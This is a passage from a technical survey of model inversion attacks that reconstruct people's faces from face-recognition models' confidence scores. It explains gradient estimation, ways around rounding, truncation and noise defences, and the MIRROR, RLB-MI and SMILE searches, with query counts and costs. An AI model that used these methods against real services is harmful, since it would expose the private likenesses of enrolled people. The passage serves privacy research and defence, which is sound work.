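Poincaré distances grow very quickly near length 1, where v lies, so the gradient remains usable at high scores. Struppek and colleagues observed that with cross-entropy, an image changes mostly while its score is low. A badly chosen starting face therefore keeps many of its original features even when its score is high. A white-box attack on a network trained on FaceScrub reached 93.95% attack accuracy with the Poincaré loss and 76.02% with cross-entropy.

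Nguyen, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2023) used logit maximisation for a different reason. In *Re-thinking Model Inversion Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks*, they argued that a search can lower cross-entropy by making an image look less like other people without making it look more like the target. They therefore raised the target logit directly and added a penalty to stop the network's internal activations from simply growing. *Model Inversion Attacks Through Target-Specific Conditional Diffusion Models* (2024) nevertheless groups all three losses as answers to vanishing gradients. It also modifies the max-margin loss to use several of the highest-scoring rival classes instead of one.

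Attackers have not settled on a single objective. Of eight gradient-based attacks in *MIBench* (2024), a benchmark of inversion methods, three use cross-entropy, two use Poincaré loss, two use max-margin loss and one maximises the logit. An attacker who sees only scores has less choice, because Poincaré loss and logit maximisation need the logits themselves. Unrounded scores are enough to compute the max-margin loss.

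Later experiments cast some doubt on how much the loss matters by itself. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, modified the attack from *Plug & Play Attacks* by going back to cross-entropy and making the initial step size ten times larger. They also tried a negatively smoothed version, whose gradient for the target logit levels off at about 0.05 instead of zero. On ResNet-152, a common deep network, at least one of these variants beat the original attack for 25 of 26 combinations of model and dataset. Plain cross-entropy with the larger step raised attack accuracy from 48.8% to 90.6% against a model trained on blends of two photographs, and the negatively smoothed variant raised it from 10.5% to 69.2% against a model trained with negative label smoothing.

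The loss and the step size changed together, so these results do not separate their effects. They show that a small or unsteady gradient need not stop an attacker who can compute it exactly, since a different step size may be enough. Changing the step size no longer helps an attacker who estimates the gradient from scores once the differences between scores are smaller than the error in them.

### High scores without a face

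Suppose only 10 of the toy classifier's 100 inputs affect what a person would notice, and the other 90 hold invisible texture. If every entry of w is 0.1 or −0.1, an attacker can raise the score from 0.018 to 0.99 by changing each invisible input by a little under 1 and leaving the visible ones unchanged. Gradient ascent would change all 100 inputs by the same amount, so the visible inputs would account for only a tenth of the squared length of each step.

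Real networks have a similar problem. In *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, Peng, Han and colleagues (2025) measured how much of a classifier's gradient lies in directions that keep an image realistic. Their alignment score is the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the nearest such direction. It is 1 if the gradient lies entirely in these directions and about √(k/d) for a random vector, where k is the number of independent realistic directions and d is the number of input dimensions. In the toy example, with k = 10 and d = 100, the gradient scores 0.32, the same as a random vector.

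In two ordinary face recognisers, the gradient's alignment with realistic directions was about 0.15 and 0.18, barely above random. Squaring these values gives the share of the gradient's squared length that lay in those directions, which was only 2% to 3%. During an attack, the model's confidence rose steadily while alignment stayed low. A pixel search on a deep network can therefore reach near-certainty with an image that shows no face, partly because the slope is steep enough to follow but points mostly towards patterns that people can't recognise.

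Restricting the search to realistic faces removes much of this noise but does not guarantee the right face. Struppek and colleagues show three generated faces that scored close to 1.0 for the same person, although none had that person's features. When they randomly cropped and resized the images, the average scores dropped almost to zero. Their attack therefore makes 100 random variations of each of 200 candidates and keeps the 50 candidates with the highest average scores. Without this filter, attack accuracy fell from 93.95% to 80.46%. An attacker with score access could run the same test with 20,000 queries per person.

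A second classifier can expose the same failure. Nguyen and colleagues ran 1,500 reconstructions from one attack through another classifier of the same people. For 26.7% of them, the target model strongly recognised the intended person but the other classifier did not.

### Averaging over nearby images

The gradient at a single image contains a lot of noise that changes from one nearby image to the next, while the useful part tends to persist. Peng and colleagues built AlignMI on this observation. The method makes 50 variants of the current image, computes the gradient at each and follows the average. It creates the variants either by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 5% of the pixel range, or by slight cropping, flipping and rotation.

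They tested both versions on three networks and two face datasets, starting from a white-box attack that already searched only among realistic faces. Noisy copies raised attack accuracy by 1.55 to 4.85 percentage points, and cropped, flipped or rotated copies by 5.24 to 12.71 points. The attacks took between 1.5 and 3.1 times as long. Noise probably helped less because classifiers are rarely trained on noisy photographs and are less confident about them.

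Averaging gradients over noisy copies gives the gradient of a blurred objective. The random-direction estimate from the previous section also follows a blurred function, so an attacker who uses it with scores gets some of this benefit, but not all of it, because 50 exact gradients contain far more information than 50 pairs of scores.

Peng and colleagues also retrained a face recogniser to make its gradients more realistic, which tests whether alignment itself makes inversion easier. Attack accuracy rose slightly, from 77.9% to 80.8%, as the model's alignment score increased from 0.175 to 0.339, but fell to 69.7% at 0.406. The model's accuracy on real photographs dropped from 96.5% to 91.8% over the same range, so the strongest training may have destroyed some of the information the attacker wanted.

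### Why robust models may be easier to invert

Adversarial training teaches a classifier to resist adversarial examples. At each step, it replaces the training photographs with slightly altered versions chosen to cause mistakes, and trains the model to label them correctly. Patterns that a tiny alteration can reverse become useless, so the model has to rely more on features such as the shape of the eyes or mouth.

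The toy classifier shows why this could help an attacker. Suppose training moves all the weight onto the ten visible inputs, so that their entries of w become 0.316 or −0.316 and the others become zero. The gradient is then nonzero only for the visible inputs. The model is also harder to fool, because changing each input by at most 0.1 can now move s by only 0.32, compared with 1 before.

Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, looked for this relationship in face recognisers. They compared 18 models, some undefended and some with one of three defences meant to limit how much a model retains about its training images. They measured each model's white-box attack accuracy and its robust accuracy, which is the share of test photographs it still classified correctly under the worst of four adversarial attacks. Nearly every model's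 robust accuracy was zero when the attacks altered the photographs by the usual amount, so they used much smaller alterations.

A formula based on robust accuracy and ordinary test accuracy predicted the inversion results with a pseudo-R² of 0.952, where 1 would be a perfect fit. On FaceScrub, for example, one defence cut attack accuracy from 88.2% to 19.0%, while robust accuracy against alterations of 0.0005 per pixel fell from 89.9% to zero. The formula has five coefficients and was fitted to 18 models, so some of the fit may be due to chance.

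Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Torp and colleagues trained ten ResNet-152 networks and randomly chose half of them for the opposite of adversarial training. They faintly altered these models' training photographs towards another person's class and trained the models to name that person, so the models learned to use patterns that people can't see. Attack accuracy fell from 84% to 6.5%. In the later study by the same three researchers, a model trained this way classified 94.1% of test photographs correctly, compared with 94.3% for an undefended model.

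Memorisation does not explain the results well. A network trained on photographs with randomly shuffled names memorised almost all of them, but attacking it produced no useful reconstructions. Another network had 97.8% of the pixels in its photographs hidden throughout training, yet the attack succeeded for 59.2% of its reconstructions, compared with 63.4% for an ordinary network with similar test accuracy.

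The later study by Smith and colleagues covered 156 combinations of 13 kinds of model, two datasets, two network designs and three versions of the attack. The original formula did badly on this wider set, with a pseudo-R² of 0.317. Adversarially trained models in particular seemed to leak much less than it predicted. The researchers then evaluated the same reconstructions with a second evaluation classifier, which was adversarially trained. The table gives the results on FaceScrub with the unmodified attack. The last column gives the reconstructions' distance from the real photographs, as measured by a separate face-recognition network. Lower numbers mean a closer match.

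| Target model | Standard evaluator | Robust evaluator | Face distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 82.3% | 46.3% | 0.806 |
| Adversarially trained | 67.6% | 93.4% | 0.758 |
| More strongly adversarially trained | 43.0% | 90.1% | 0.849 |

The two evaluators give opposite results on whether adversarial training makes inversion easier. The robust evaluator may be better at recognising visible features, or it may simply give higher scores to images from models trained the same way. Face distance is inconclusive, since one adversarially trained model did slightly better than the undefended model and the other slightly worse. A test with human judges would be more convincing. Smith and colleagues do cite a 2019 study by Mejia and colleagues that also found adversarially trained models more vulnerable.

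The two Dartmouth studies also reach different conclusions about defences that work by disrupting the attacker's gradients. The earlier one concluded that robust accuracy does not predict inversion for these defences. The later one found that it largely does, if the attack adapts to the defence and the robust evaluator scores the result. With both changes, a formula fitted only to the original kinds of model reached a pseudo-R² of 0.740 on the other kinds, up from 0.598 with neither change. The alignment score of Peng and colleagues reached only 0.085. It may describe part of how inversion works, but it predicts poorly which models are vulnerable.

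Making the API's answers robust can also protect a model. In *Robust Privacy*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cut the success of a label-only attack from 73% to 4% by releasing labels that stay the same throughout a neighbourhood of each query. This hides the effect of small changes to the query from the attacker, whereas adversarial training changes which features the model uses.

Both Dartmouth studies gave the attacker exact gradients. An attacker with only score access also has to detect the slope despite any error in the scores. Scores therefore help where changes to the image's content also change the scores by a detectable amount.

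## Rounded, truncated and noisy scores

An operator can keep publishing scores but make small changes in them harder to see, usually by rounding the scores, returning only the highest few, or adding random noise. Each method hides different information, and an attacker can partly work around each one.

### Rounding turns the slope into a staircase

An API that rounds to the nearest multiple of r returns

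q(x) = r · round(pₜ(x) / r)

instead of the exact score. As the guess moves uphill, this reading stays the same for a while and then jumps by r. The slope between jumps is zero, so a probe shows nothing unless it carries the score over the edge of a step.

Suppose the toy classifier's API rounds to 0.01. The exact score is 0.0180 at the starting point and 0.0198 after a step of 0.1 along w. The API returns 0.02 for both, so the attacker can no longer tell that the step helped. It returns 0.02 for every score between 0.015 and 0.025, so the guess has to move 0.34 uphill along w, or 0.18 downhill, before the output changes.

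A larger probe can cross an edge. The table shows central differences along w at the starting point, where the true slope is 0.0177.

| Probe size σ | Rounded scores (uphill, downhill) | Slope from rounded scores | Slope from exact scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02, 0.02 | 0 | 0.0177 |
| 0.2 | 0.02, 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.0178 |
| 0.5 | 0.03, 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.0183 |
| 1 | 0.05, 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.0204 |
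| 2 | 0.12, 0.00 | 0.030 | 0.0292 |

At σ = 0.2 the estimate is 42% too high because of rounding. At σ = 2 it is 70% too high, mostly because the score curves over that distance. The error bound in the section on gradient estimates applies to rounded scores if ε is half a rounding step, and it gives a best probe size of about 0.5 for the toy classifier. Rounding ten times as coarsely makes the best probe about 2.2 times as large and the smallest error the bound can guarantee about 4.6 times as large. Larger probes can therefore recover a slope from coarsely rounded scores, but less accurately.

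How the attacker spreads a probe over the inputs matters more. If every entry of w is 0.1 or −0.1, raising a single input by 0.1 changes s by only 0.01, and the attacker would have to raise it by about 1.9 before a negative entry lowered the reading. A pixel that ranges from 0 to 1 can't change by that much. A random probe changes all 100 inputs, so with σ = 0.1 it typically moves s by 0.1. Most probes still don't change the reading, but about one pair in 15 crosses an edge, and the attacker can average over many pairs. Reaching a given accuracy then takes about three times as many pairs as with exact scores. With σ = 0.5, it takes only about 4% more pairs than with exact scores.

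The toy classifier makes wide probes look better than they are, because its gradient points the same way everywhere. A random probe with σ = 0.5 moves the guess by about 5, which is more than the distance from the starting point to the decision boundary. In a neural network, averaging over such a wide area could blur the details of a face.

Rounding also hinders the attacker more in some parts of the search than in others. A change of 0.01 in the score corresponds to a distance of 0.52 along w near the starting point, but only 0.04 at the decision boundary, where the score is steepest. Every score below r/2 rounds to zero, however far the guess is from the target class, so if the API rounds to 0.1, the toy attacker sees 0.0 until the guess has moved 1.06 along w. If the API rounds to 0.01, every score above 0.995 becomes 1.00, and the attacker can't improve the guess further by following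 the score.

### The 2015 rounding test

Fredrikson and colleagues tested rounding as a defence against their own attack, MI-Face, estimating gradients from the scores. They used only the softmax regression model, which had given the clearest faces, and compared raw 64-bit scores with scores rounded to 0.001, 0.005, 0.01 and 0.05. Coarser rounding made the reconstructions worse. At 0.05 the face was no longer recognisable, and at 0.1 the attack produced no image.

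The result at 0.1 is probably due to small scores being rounded to zero. The model distinguished 40 people, so an image that matches no one in particular would score about 0.025 for each person. Rounded to the nearest 0.1, that score becomes zero unless it doubles to 0.05. The attack started from a black image, and changing any single pixel is unlikely to double a score. Every entry of the estimated gradient would then be zero, and the image would stay black.

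The researchers concluded that an API could publish scores precise enough for many purposes and still resist reconstruction, but they said they had not tested attacks adapted to the rounding. Several obvious adaptations remain untested. Their attack appears to have changed one pixel at a time, and rounding hides the effects of such changes best. An attacker could instead randomly change all 10,304 pixels by a given amount, which typically moves a logit about 100 times as far as changing one pixel by that amount. An attacker could also start from a photograph of a stranger whose score for the target is already above the first rounding edge. The test shows that rounding stopped one search on one simple model, but it gives little idea of how coarse the rounding would have to be to stop a better search.

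### Match scores in biometrics

Biometrics researchers had argued about the same defence more than ten years earlier. A face or fingerprint system stores a template, a compact description of an enrolled person's features, and compares new images with it to produce a match score. Vendors often claimed that nobody could recreate the original image from the template. According to Adler (2007), in *Biometric System Security*, Soutar and colleagues were the first to propose that hill climbing could recreate the image in practice. The search needs only the match scores, so encrypting the template doesn't prevent it.

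Soutar and colleagues also suggested quantising the match score as a defence, so that the system returns it only in a limited number of levels. A small change to the image would then rarely raise the score by a whole level, so a hill-climbing attacker usually couldn't tell whether the change had helped. The proposal became part of the BioAPI standard for biometric software. A specification from The Open Group, an industry standards body, states that returning scores only in discrete steps "eliminates this method of attack". It adds that the step size needed depends on the type of biometric and the algorithm, but doesn't specify a size.

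Hill climbing fails on a quantised score because the guess usually lies in the middle of a step, where small changes don't alter the score. They become visible again if the attacker can move the guess to the edge of the step. In the toy classifier with rounding to 0.01, the attacker can find two guesses that score 0.02 and 0.03 and repeatedly halve the distance between them. About six halvings bring the guess to within 0.01 of the edge in s. Raising one entry of the guess by 0.1 then changes the score to 0.03 if the matching entry of w is positive, and leaves it at 0.02 if that entry is negative. After one query for each of the 100 entries, the attacker knows every sign.

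Adler (2004), in *Images Can Be Regenerated from Quantized Biometric Match Score Data*, used this idea to reconstruct faces. The attack built its images from eigenfaces, patterns computed from a public collection of photographs, and started from whichever of several public faces matched the target best. It then repeated the following steps 3,000 times:

1. Choose one of 100 eigenfaces and one quarter of the image at random.
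2. Add random noise to the diagonally opposite quarter, with just enough strength to lower the match score by one level. A bisection search finds that strength.
3. Add the eigenface to the chosen quarter at 15 different strengths, including zero, and query each version.
4. Keep the strength with the highest score and remove the noise.

The noise brings the total score just below an edge, so even a slight improvement in the chosen quarter can lift it back over. This works if the matcher roughly adds up evidence from different parts of the face, because the attacker can then degrade one part while testing another.

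Adler attacked a commercial face-recognition program, using five target faces and three quantisation step sizes. The smallest step, 0.001, was effectively no quantisation. The largest, 1.0, could change the estimated probability that two images show the same person by up to 10.6 percentage points. For a typical face, this probability rose from 0.229 to 0.998 without quantisation, 0.997 with steps of 0.5 and 0.978 with steps of 1.0. It ended above 0.95 for all five faces, even with the largest steps.

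Quantisation slowed the search. Each run used 135,000 comparisons, or 45 per round. Only 15 of the 45 tested eigenface strengths, so finding the edge probably took most of the rest. Coarse levels also produce ties among the 15 versions, so the attacker cannot tell which is best. The search could still continue because neither problem removes the information at the edge. A run took about two hours on the computer of the time.

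There are two reasons for caution about these results. Adler reports that, with the largest steps, the reconstructed image would not have passed a system set to accept 1% of impostors. The probabilities also come from the match scores of the same program that guided the search, so they may partly reflect features that raise the program's score but that a person wouldn't recognise. Scores from a different face-recognition program would have been better evidence of a likeness.

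Some systems with coarse scores are vulnerable even to an ordinary hill climber. In *Hill-Climbing and Brute-Force Attacks on Biometric Systems*, Martinez-Diaz, Fierrez-Aguilar and colleagues (2006) attacked a fingerprint matcher on a smart card that returned whole numbers from 0 to 100. They generated 100 random templates, kept the one with the highest score and changed its minutiae, the points where fingerprint ridges end or split. The most effective version started with 25 minutiae and restricted them to the part of the finger where they usually occur. It gained access to 146 of 150 accounts. For 123 of them, it needed fewer than 640 attempts, the average number needed when trying real fingerprints one after another.

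Larger changes raised the score more often. Moving a minutia to a neighbouring cell or turning it raised the score an average of 1.2 times per attack, while adding, replacing or deleting one did so between 4.6 and 5.7 times. When the researchers used only additions and replacements, the number of accounts broken within 640 attempts rose from 52 to 123. Whole-number scores probably hid some of the smaller improvements, although the matcher may also have ignored small shifts by design. The attack only had to get a template accepted, which is easier than reconstructing the person's fingerprint.

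In 2007 Adler concluded that operators should either restrict what images people can submit or return only "match" or "no match". Even the second option may not be enough. *Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results* (2026) reconstructs templates with negligible error from accept-or-reject answers alone, the coarsest possible score, then turns them into face images with a generative model. The attacker must be able to submit enough templates directly, which is stronger access than uploading photographs.

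### When the target class is missing from the list

Truncation removes most of the scores but leaves the rest exact. If the four-person recogniser returns only its top two classes, an attacker looking for Dev sees Ana at 0.681 and Ben at 0.251. The remaining 0.068 belongs to Chloe and Dev together, and the attacker can't tell how it is split between them. The attacker could look for changes that lower Ana's score, but these might raise Ben's instead of Dev's. Dev's score appears only when it enters the top two, and by then the guess is already fairly similar to Dev by the model's measure.

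How much a truncated list of scores hides depends on the number of classes. With two classes, as in the toy classifier, it hides nothing, because an exact score of 0.982 for "other" means the score for "target" is 0.018. With 1,000 people and a list of the top ten, the target is missing for most inputs, and a search that starts from a grey image may never receive the score it is supposed to raise. A minimum confidence can hide even more. If an API returns only softmax scores above 0.5, a class can't appear until it is already the predicted label.

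Ilyas and colleagues solved the corresponding problem for adversarial examples by starting from an image of the target class, rather than the original photograph, and gradually making it resemble the original. Their attack alternates between moving the image as close to the original as it can while keeping the target class on the list, and using estimated gradients to raise the target score so that the image can move closer again. If a gradient step pushes the target off the list, the attack tries a shorter one.

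The method succeeded for 93.6% of images when the API returned only the top class and its score, although it needed more queries than with the full vector. The researchers also used it on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that returned a varying number of classes with scores that didn't add up to 1.

An inversion attacker is trying to produce a photograph of Dev and so can't start from one, but can start from any image for which the model lists Dev. To find one, the attacker can submit public photographs of strangers until Dev's name appears. If a model covers 1,000 people and lists ten, each name appears for one photograph in 100 on average, so this might take around 100 queries. It might take around 1,000 if the model returns only the top class. Some names will need many more, because a model rarely spreads strangers evenly across its classes. The same approach works for a biometric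 system that accepts or rejects. Adler puts the expected number of attempts at about one divided by the false accept rate, which is the share of impostors the system accepts.

From there, inversion is simpler than the attack by Ilyas and colleagues, because it doesn't have to return to an original photograph. The attacker only has to raise Dev's score, which normally also keeps Dev on the list. Truncation therefore mainly adds queries at the start of the search. It also hides other classes' scores, so the attacker can't always calculate the margin, but an exact top score p still gives ln(p/(1 − p)), which keeps rising when p is almost 1. The starting face may be a more serious problem, because Struppek and colleagues observed that a search can keep many features of a badly chosen starting face even when it reaches a high score.

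### Noise that averages out and noise that doesn't

An API can also add a small random number to each score. If it draws a new one for every query, an attacker can send the same input repeatedly and average the answers. Averaging R answers reduces the error to about 1/√R of a single answer's error, so halving the error takes four times as many queries.

Suppose the toy classifier's API adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The scores at two points along w, 0.1 on either side of the starting point, differ by 0.0035, which the noise would hide in a single pair of answers. After about 64 queries at each point, the difference is twice its standard error. Changing a single input instead produces a difference a tenth as large, so the attacker needs about 6,400 queries on each side. Testing all 100 inputs would take about 1.3 million queries, compared with 200 for exact scores.

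Random directions let the attacker average out the noise with far fewer queries, because averaging over different directions also averages the noise and no query has to be repeated. With σ = 0.1, the noise multiplies the number of pairs needed for a given accuracy by about 17. With σ = 0.5, the factor is only about 1.5, because wider probes produce larger differences in score while the noise stays the same. Wider probes are also the remedy for rounding, and they have the same drawback in both cases, which is that the attacker follows a more heavily blurred score.

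Adding noise before rounding can help the attacker recover the digits that rounding removes. Without noise, an API that rounds to 0.01 always returns 0.02 for both 0.0180 and 0.0198. If it first adds fresh noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 to each answer, it sometimes returns 0.01 or 0.03, and the higher score produces more of the high values. Over many queries, the averages settle close to 0.0180 and 0.0198, and the attacker can tell the two scores apart with about 80 answers for each.

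To prevent averaging, the API can make the noise a fixed function of the input, for instance computed from the pixel values and a secret key. The same image then always gets the same error, so repeating the query gives the attacker no new information. But if the noise changes completely whenever a single pixel changes slightly, the attacker can query many almost identical images instead. Their true scores are nearly equal while their errors differ, so the average again approaches the true score. The random-direction estimate does this automatically, because it almost never sends the same image twice.

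Fixed noise is a serious obstacle only if neighbouring images share it. The error then changes gradually from one image to the next, so it has its own slope, which averaging over nearby images can't remove. To mislead the toy attacker at the starting point, that slope would have to be comparable to the true slope of 0.0177. The label defence by Jin and colleagues has a similar effect. In both cases an attacker has to query more distant images to get new information, and the results may be of little use for finding a small change that improves the current guess.

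## Searching a generator's latent space with confidence scores

The eigenface attack described earlier needed only 40,000 queries per face because it searched over 1,024 weights instead of thousands of pixels. Most recent inversion attacks take this idea further by searching the latent space of a generator, which turns a short list of numbers (the latent vector z) into a realistic image G(z). The goal becomes

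z* = arg max pₜ(G(z)), over all latent vectors z

and the reconstruction is G(z*). The target model still receives an ordinary image and returns ordinary scores, but the attacker now adjusts z instead of the pixels.

### Why latent vectors are easier to search than pixels

The generator usually comes from a GAN (generative adversarial network), a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator turns random latent vectors into images, and the other network is trained to distinguish those images from real photographs. After training on public photographs of faces, the generator can produce any number of new faces, which the attacker can use as guesses.

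A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, while a latent vector for StyleGAN, a widely used face generator, has 512. Estimating a gradient by central differences therefore takes 1,024 queries in latent space instead of 301,056 in pixel space. Small changes to the latent vector also tend to change visible features, such as the width of a nose, more than small changes to single pixels do.

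The generator also filters the gradient. By the chain rule, the gradient of the score with respect to z is Jᵀ∇pₜ, where the matrix J describes how each pixel changes with each latent number. Multiplying by Jᵀ removes any part of ∇pₜ that the generator can't produce, including most of the unrealistic directions that Peng and colleagues found to dominate the gradient. If a generator varies only the ten visible inputs in the earlier toy example, the attacker needs 20 queries instead of 200 for a central-difference gradient, and every change that raises the score is visible.

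This search works only if the public images resemble the private ones closely enough for the generator to produce something like the target. If the toy generator varied ten directions chosen at random, the best input it could produce would typically point about 72° away from w, no matter how many queries the attacker sent.

### MIRROR: a genetic search

Even a good generator can produce images that don't look like faces. *MIRROR* (An, Tao and colleagues, 2022) searched StyleGAN's latent vectors while keeping every number in a vector within its usual range. Three of the four final images it examined closely were unrecognisable. Vectors for similar faces were also scattered throughout the space, so the search easily got stuck.

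StyleGAN offers a way around this because it works in two stages. A first network converts z, whose entries follow a bell curve, into another list of numbers, w (unrelated to the toy classifier's w), and a second network draws the face from w. Similar faces lie closer together in the space of w, but the values there have an irregular distribution, which makes it hard to tell when a search has left the region of normal faces. MIRROR therefore searches over w but checks each candidate one operation earlier, where the values roughly follow a bell curve. That last operation only multiplies negative numbers by 0.2, so the attack can easily undo it, limit each number to within one standard deviation of its mean, and reapply the operation.

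With score access, MIRROR uses a genetic algorithm, a form of evolutionary search:

1. Generate a large number of random faces, query the target model with each and keep those with the highest target scores as the first generation.
2. Copy the best candidate unchanged into the next generation.
3. Choose pairs of parents at random, with higher-scoring candidates more likely to be chosen.
4. Combine each pair into a child, taking each number from one parent or the other. If the parents score 0.3 and 0.1, each number has a 75% chance of coming from the first.
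5. Randomly change some of the child's numbers, then apply the limits described above.
6. Query the new generation and repeat until a score passes a threshold or the allowed number of generations runs out.

The algorithm uses only the target's score and ignores the rest of the confidence vector. It works only if that score is above zero for some candidates, which coarse rounding could prevent.

An and colleagues tested the attack on two commercial services, Microsoft Azure's face recognition and Clarifai, after uploading photographs of eight people to each. Both services assigned every reconstruction to the right person, but a separate classifier did so for only three of the eight (37.5%) on each service. The attack on Azure took about 2,000 queries. With so few people enrolled, random faces probably gave the search a good starting point for each person, so this query count is a poor guide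 to how many queries the attack would need on a service with thousands of people.

A simpler method, generating random faces and keeping the one with the highest score, beat earlier inversion attacks in most comparisons. People preferred MIRROR's results to this method's in only about 68% of choices. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from the generator and the initial selection.

### RLB-MI: a trained search policy

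Han, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Black-Box Model Inversion Attacks*, replaced the genetic algorithm with reinforcement learning, which trains a program (the agent) by rewarding choices that lead to good results. Their attack, RLB-MI, trains a new agent for each target. In each round, the attack

1. draws a random latent vector s;
2. gives s to the agent, which proposes another latent vector a;
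3. computes a new vector s′ = αs + (1 − α)a, where α sets how much of the random start remains;
4. queries the target model with G(s′) and G(a) and calculates a reward;
5. updates the agent so that its later proposals earn higher rewards.

The reward is

R = 2 log pₜ(G(s′)) + 2 log pₜ(G(a)) + 8 log max{ε, m(s′)}

where m(s′) is the margin, here the target's score minus the highest other score for G(s′), and ε is 10⁻⁷. The small constant is there because a negative margin has no logarithm.

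The main experiments used 40,000 rounds per target with α = 0. When α = 0, s′ equals a, so the two queried images are identical and the first two terms of the reward add up to 4 log pₜ.

The heavily weighted third term stays constant until the target becomes the top class. For the earlier photograph labelled "Ana", raising Dev's score from 0.012 to 0.3 while Ana remains ahead adds about 13 to the reward, using natural logarithms. Moving from a tie with Ana to a lead of 0.01 adds about 92 through the third term alone. Much of the reward therefore comes from crossing the decision boundary, which an attacker could also detect from the label alone. The scores are most useful before that point, while the label stays the same. *PPO-MI* (Shou, 2025) replaces the log scores with label matches in a similar attack, but it reports conflicting accuracies for the same model.

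Han and colleagues tested RLB-MI on 64-by-64-pixel face images. Against Face.evoLVe, a face recogniser trained on 1,000 people from CelebA, RLB-MI reached 79.3% attack accuracy, compared with 53.0% for MIRROR and 74.1% for KED-MI, a white-box attack. How an attacker uses the confidence scores can matter as much as having them. Two other learning algorithms, given the same kind of reward, reached only 38.0% and 67.7%.

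More queries did not always help. The attack's accuracy peaked at 25,000 rounds against a model that recognized 50 people and at 36,000 against one that recognized 200, then declined as the agent overfitted to the target model, much as in the longest eigenface searches.

### Some people are much easier to reach than others

Both attacks begin with random faces, which don't cover the target model's classes evenly. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Head to Tail*, generated 20,000 faces with a GAN trained on CelebA and labelled them with a ResNet-50 recogniser that distinguished 8,631 people. The recogniser assigned no faces to 65.9% of these people and five or more to only 9%. If every person had been equally likely, about 10% would have received none.

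More samples help slowly. The table shows the share of people who received no face from either of two generators.

| Faces generated | CelebA generator | FFHQ generator |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 88.1% | 84.5% |
| 5,000 | 82.4% | 75.7% |
| 10,000 | 74.9% | 66.0% |
| 20,000 | 65.9% | 53.8% |

FFHQ contains more varied faces than CelebA, which probably explains its better coverage. Even with 40,000 generated faces, more than half of the people received none. A more powerful generator trained on the same photographs made little difference, and the people who had received many faces mostly received more.

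Some people are easy to reach with either generator. Li and colleagues listed the 300 people who received the most faces from each, and 63 people appeared on both lists, while two random lists would share about ten. Average attack accuracy can therefore hide large differences in risk. Someone whose face the target model matches to many public photographs may be much more exposed than someone else in the same database.

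If the model labels none of the generated faces as a particular person, an attacker who sees the full confidence vector can still search for that person's face, because every answer includes a score for that person. With only the top class, the attacker may have no face from which to start the search.

### SMILE: one set of queries for every target

Li and colleagues designed their own attack, SMILE, around this uneven coverage. It uses its first queries to train a surrogate model, which the attacker can then use for every target:

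1. Generate 2,500 faces, query the target model with each and save the full confidence vectors.
2. Take a face-recognition network already trained on other people, keep most of its layers fixed, and train three new final parts to reproduce the saved answers.
3. Run a white-box attack on this surrogate for each target, which takes no queries.
4. Use the resulting face as the starting point for a gradient-free search on the real target model, with about 1,000 queries per person.

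An automatic tool called NGOpt selected a refined form of hill climbing as the algorithm for the last step. The attack also lets the latent numbers vary more widely than MIRROR does, up to 1.7 standard deviations from their means.

The full vector of scores matters most when training the surrogate. When the target model labels a generated face "Ana", it also gives a score for each of the other 8,630 people. If Dev's score is higher than a stranger's would usually be, the surrogate can learn something about Dev's appearance even though Dev never gets the top score. The 2,500 answers contain about 21.6 million scores, whereas hard-label answers would contain only 2,500 labels.

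The results suggest that the lower-ranked scores carry useful information. With 2,500 faces from the FFHQ generator, only 15.5% of the people were the top class for any face, but the best surrogate correctly identified the person in 20.5% of private test photographs. It must therefore have learned to recognise some people for whom it had no labelled example, unless the test set contained disproportionately many photographs of the people for whom it had one.

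Li and colleagues also trained surrogates on the target model's answers to 2,500 real private photographs, which an attacker wouldn't normally have. This gave an accuracy of only 11.7% on another recogniser of the same people, compared with 36.5% when they used generated faces instead. The researchers think this happened because the model was very confident about the private photographs, so its answers contained little beyond the label. Its scores for strangers were spread over more people.

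Coarse scores could therefore also make SMILE much less effective. With 8,631 people, the average score is about 0.0001, so rounding to 0.001 or returning only the ten highest scores would remove most of the vector. The attacker could still train on what remained, but would learn less about people who rarely rank highly.

### How many queries the attacks need

The next table uses the query counts from Li and colleagues. The setup queries have to be sent only once per target model.

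| Attack | Setup | Each person | 1 person | 10 people | 50 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRROR | 100,000 | 20,000 | 120,000 | 300,000 | 1.1 million |
| RLB-MI | 0 | 80,000 | 80,000 | 800,000 | 4 million |
| SMILE | 2,500 | 1,000 | 3,500 | 12,500 | 52,500 |

The same paper gives $0.001 per call as the lowest price for commercial face recognition. At that price, reconstructing one face costs $120 with MIRROR, $80 with RLB-MI and $3.50 with SMILE. The RLB-MI figure is based on two queries per round, but the two images are identical when α = 0, so an attacker could reuse the first answer and need only 40,000 queries.

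Fewer queries per person also make an attack harder to notice. A search aimed at one person sends thousands of similar faces, which a provider could detect and block. SMILE's setup queries contain unrelated faces, and only the last 1,000 queries of the attack focus on the target.

The comparison slightly favours SMILE, because SMILE also needs a face-recognition network trained on other people. Such networks are easy to find online, but MIRROR and RLB-MI don't use one. Some of SMILE's saving in queries comes from this extra knowledge about faces.

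### Accuracy and ablations

Li and colleagues attacked six publicly available face recognisers, each covering between 2,622 and 10,575 people. They tried to reconstruct the faces of 49 people per model and evaluated the results with another model trained on the same dataset. The table shows attack accuracy with the CelebA generator. SMILE's surrogate is an InceptionV1 network. The white-box column shows results for the attack by Struppek and colleagues.

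| Target model (training data) | MIRROR | RLB-MI | SMILE | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 (VGGFace) | 59.2% | 71.4% | 71.4% | 98.0% |
| VGG16BN (VGGFace) | 57.1% | 71.4% | 63.3% | 100% |
| ResNet-50 (VGGFace2) | 24.5% | 42.9% | 44.2% | 100% |
| InceptionV1 (VGGFace2) | 26.5% | 40.8% | 41.5% | 93.9% |
| InceptionV1 (CASIA) | 28.6% | 16.3% | 45.8% | 77.6% |
| SphereFace (CASIA) | 16.3% | 0.0% | 39.5% | 57.1% |

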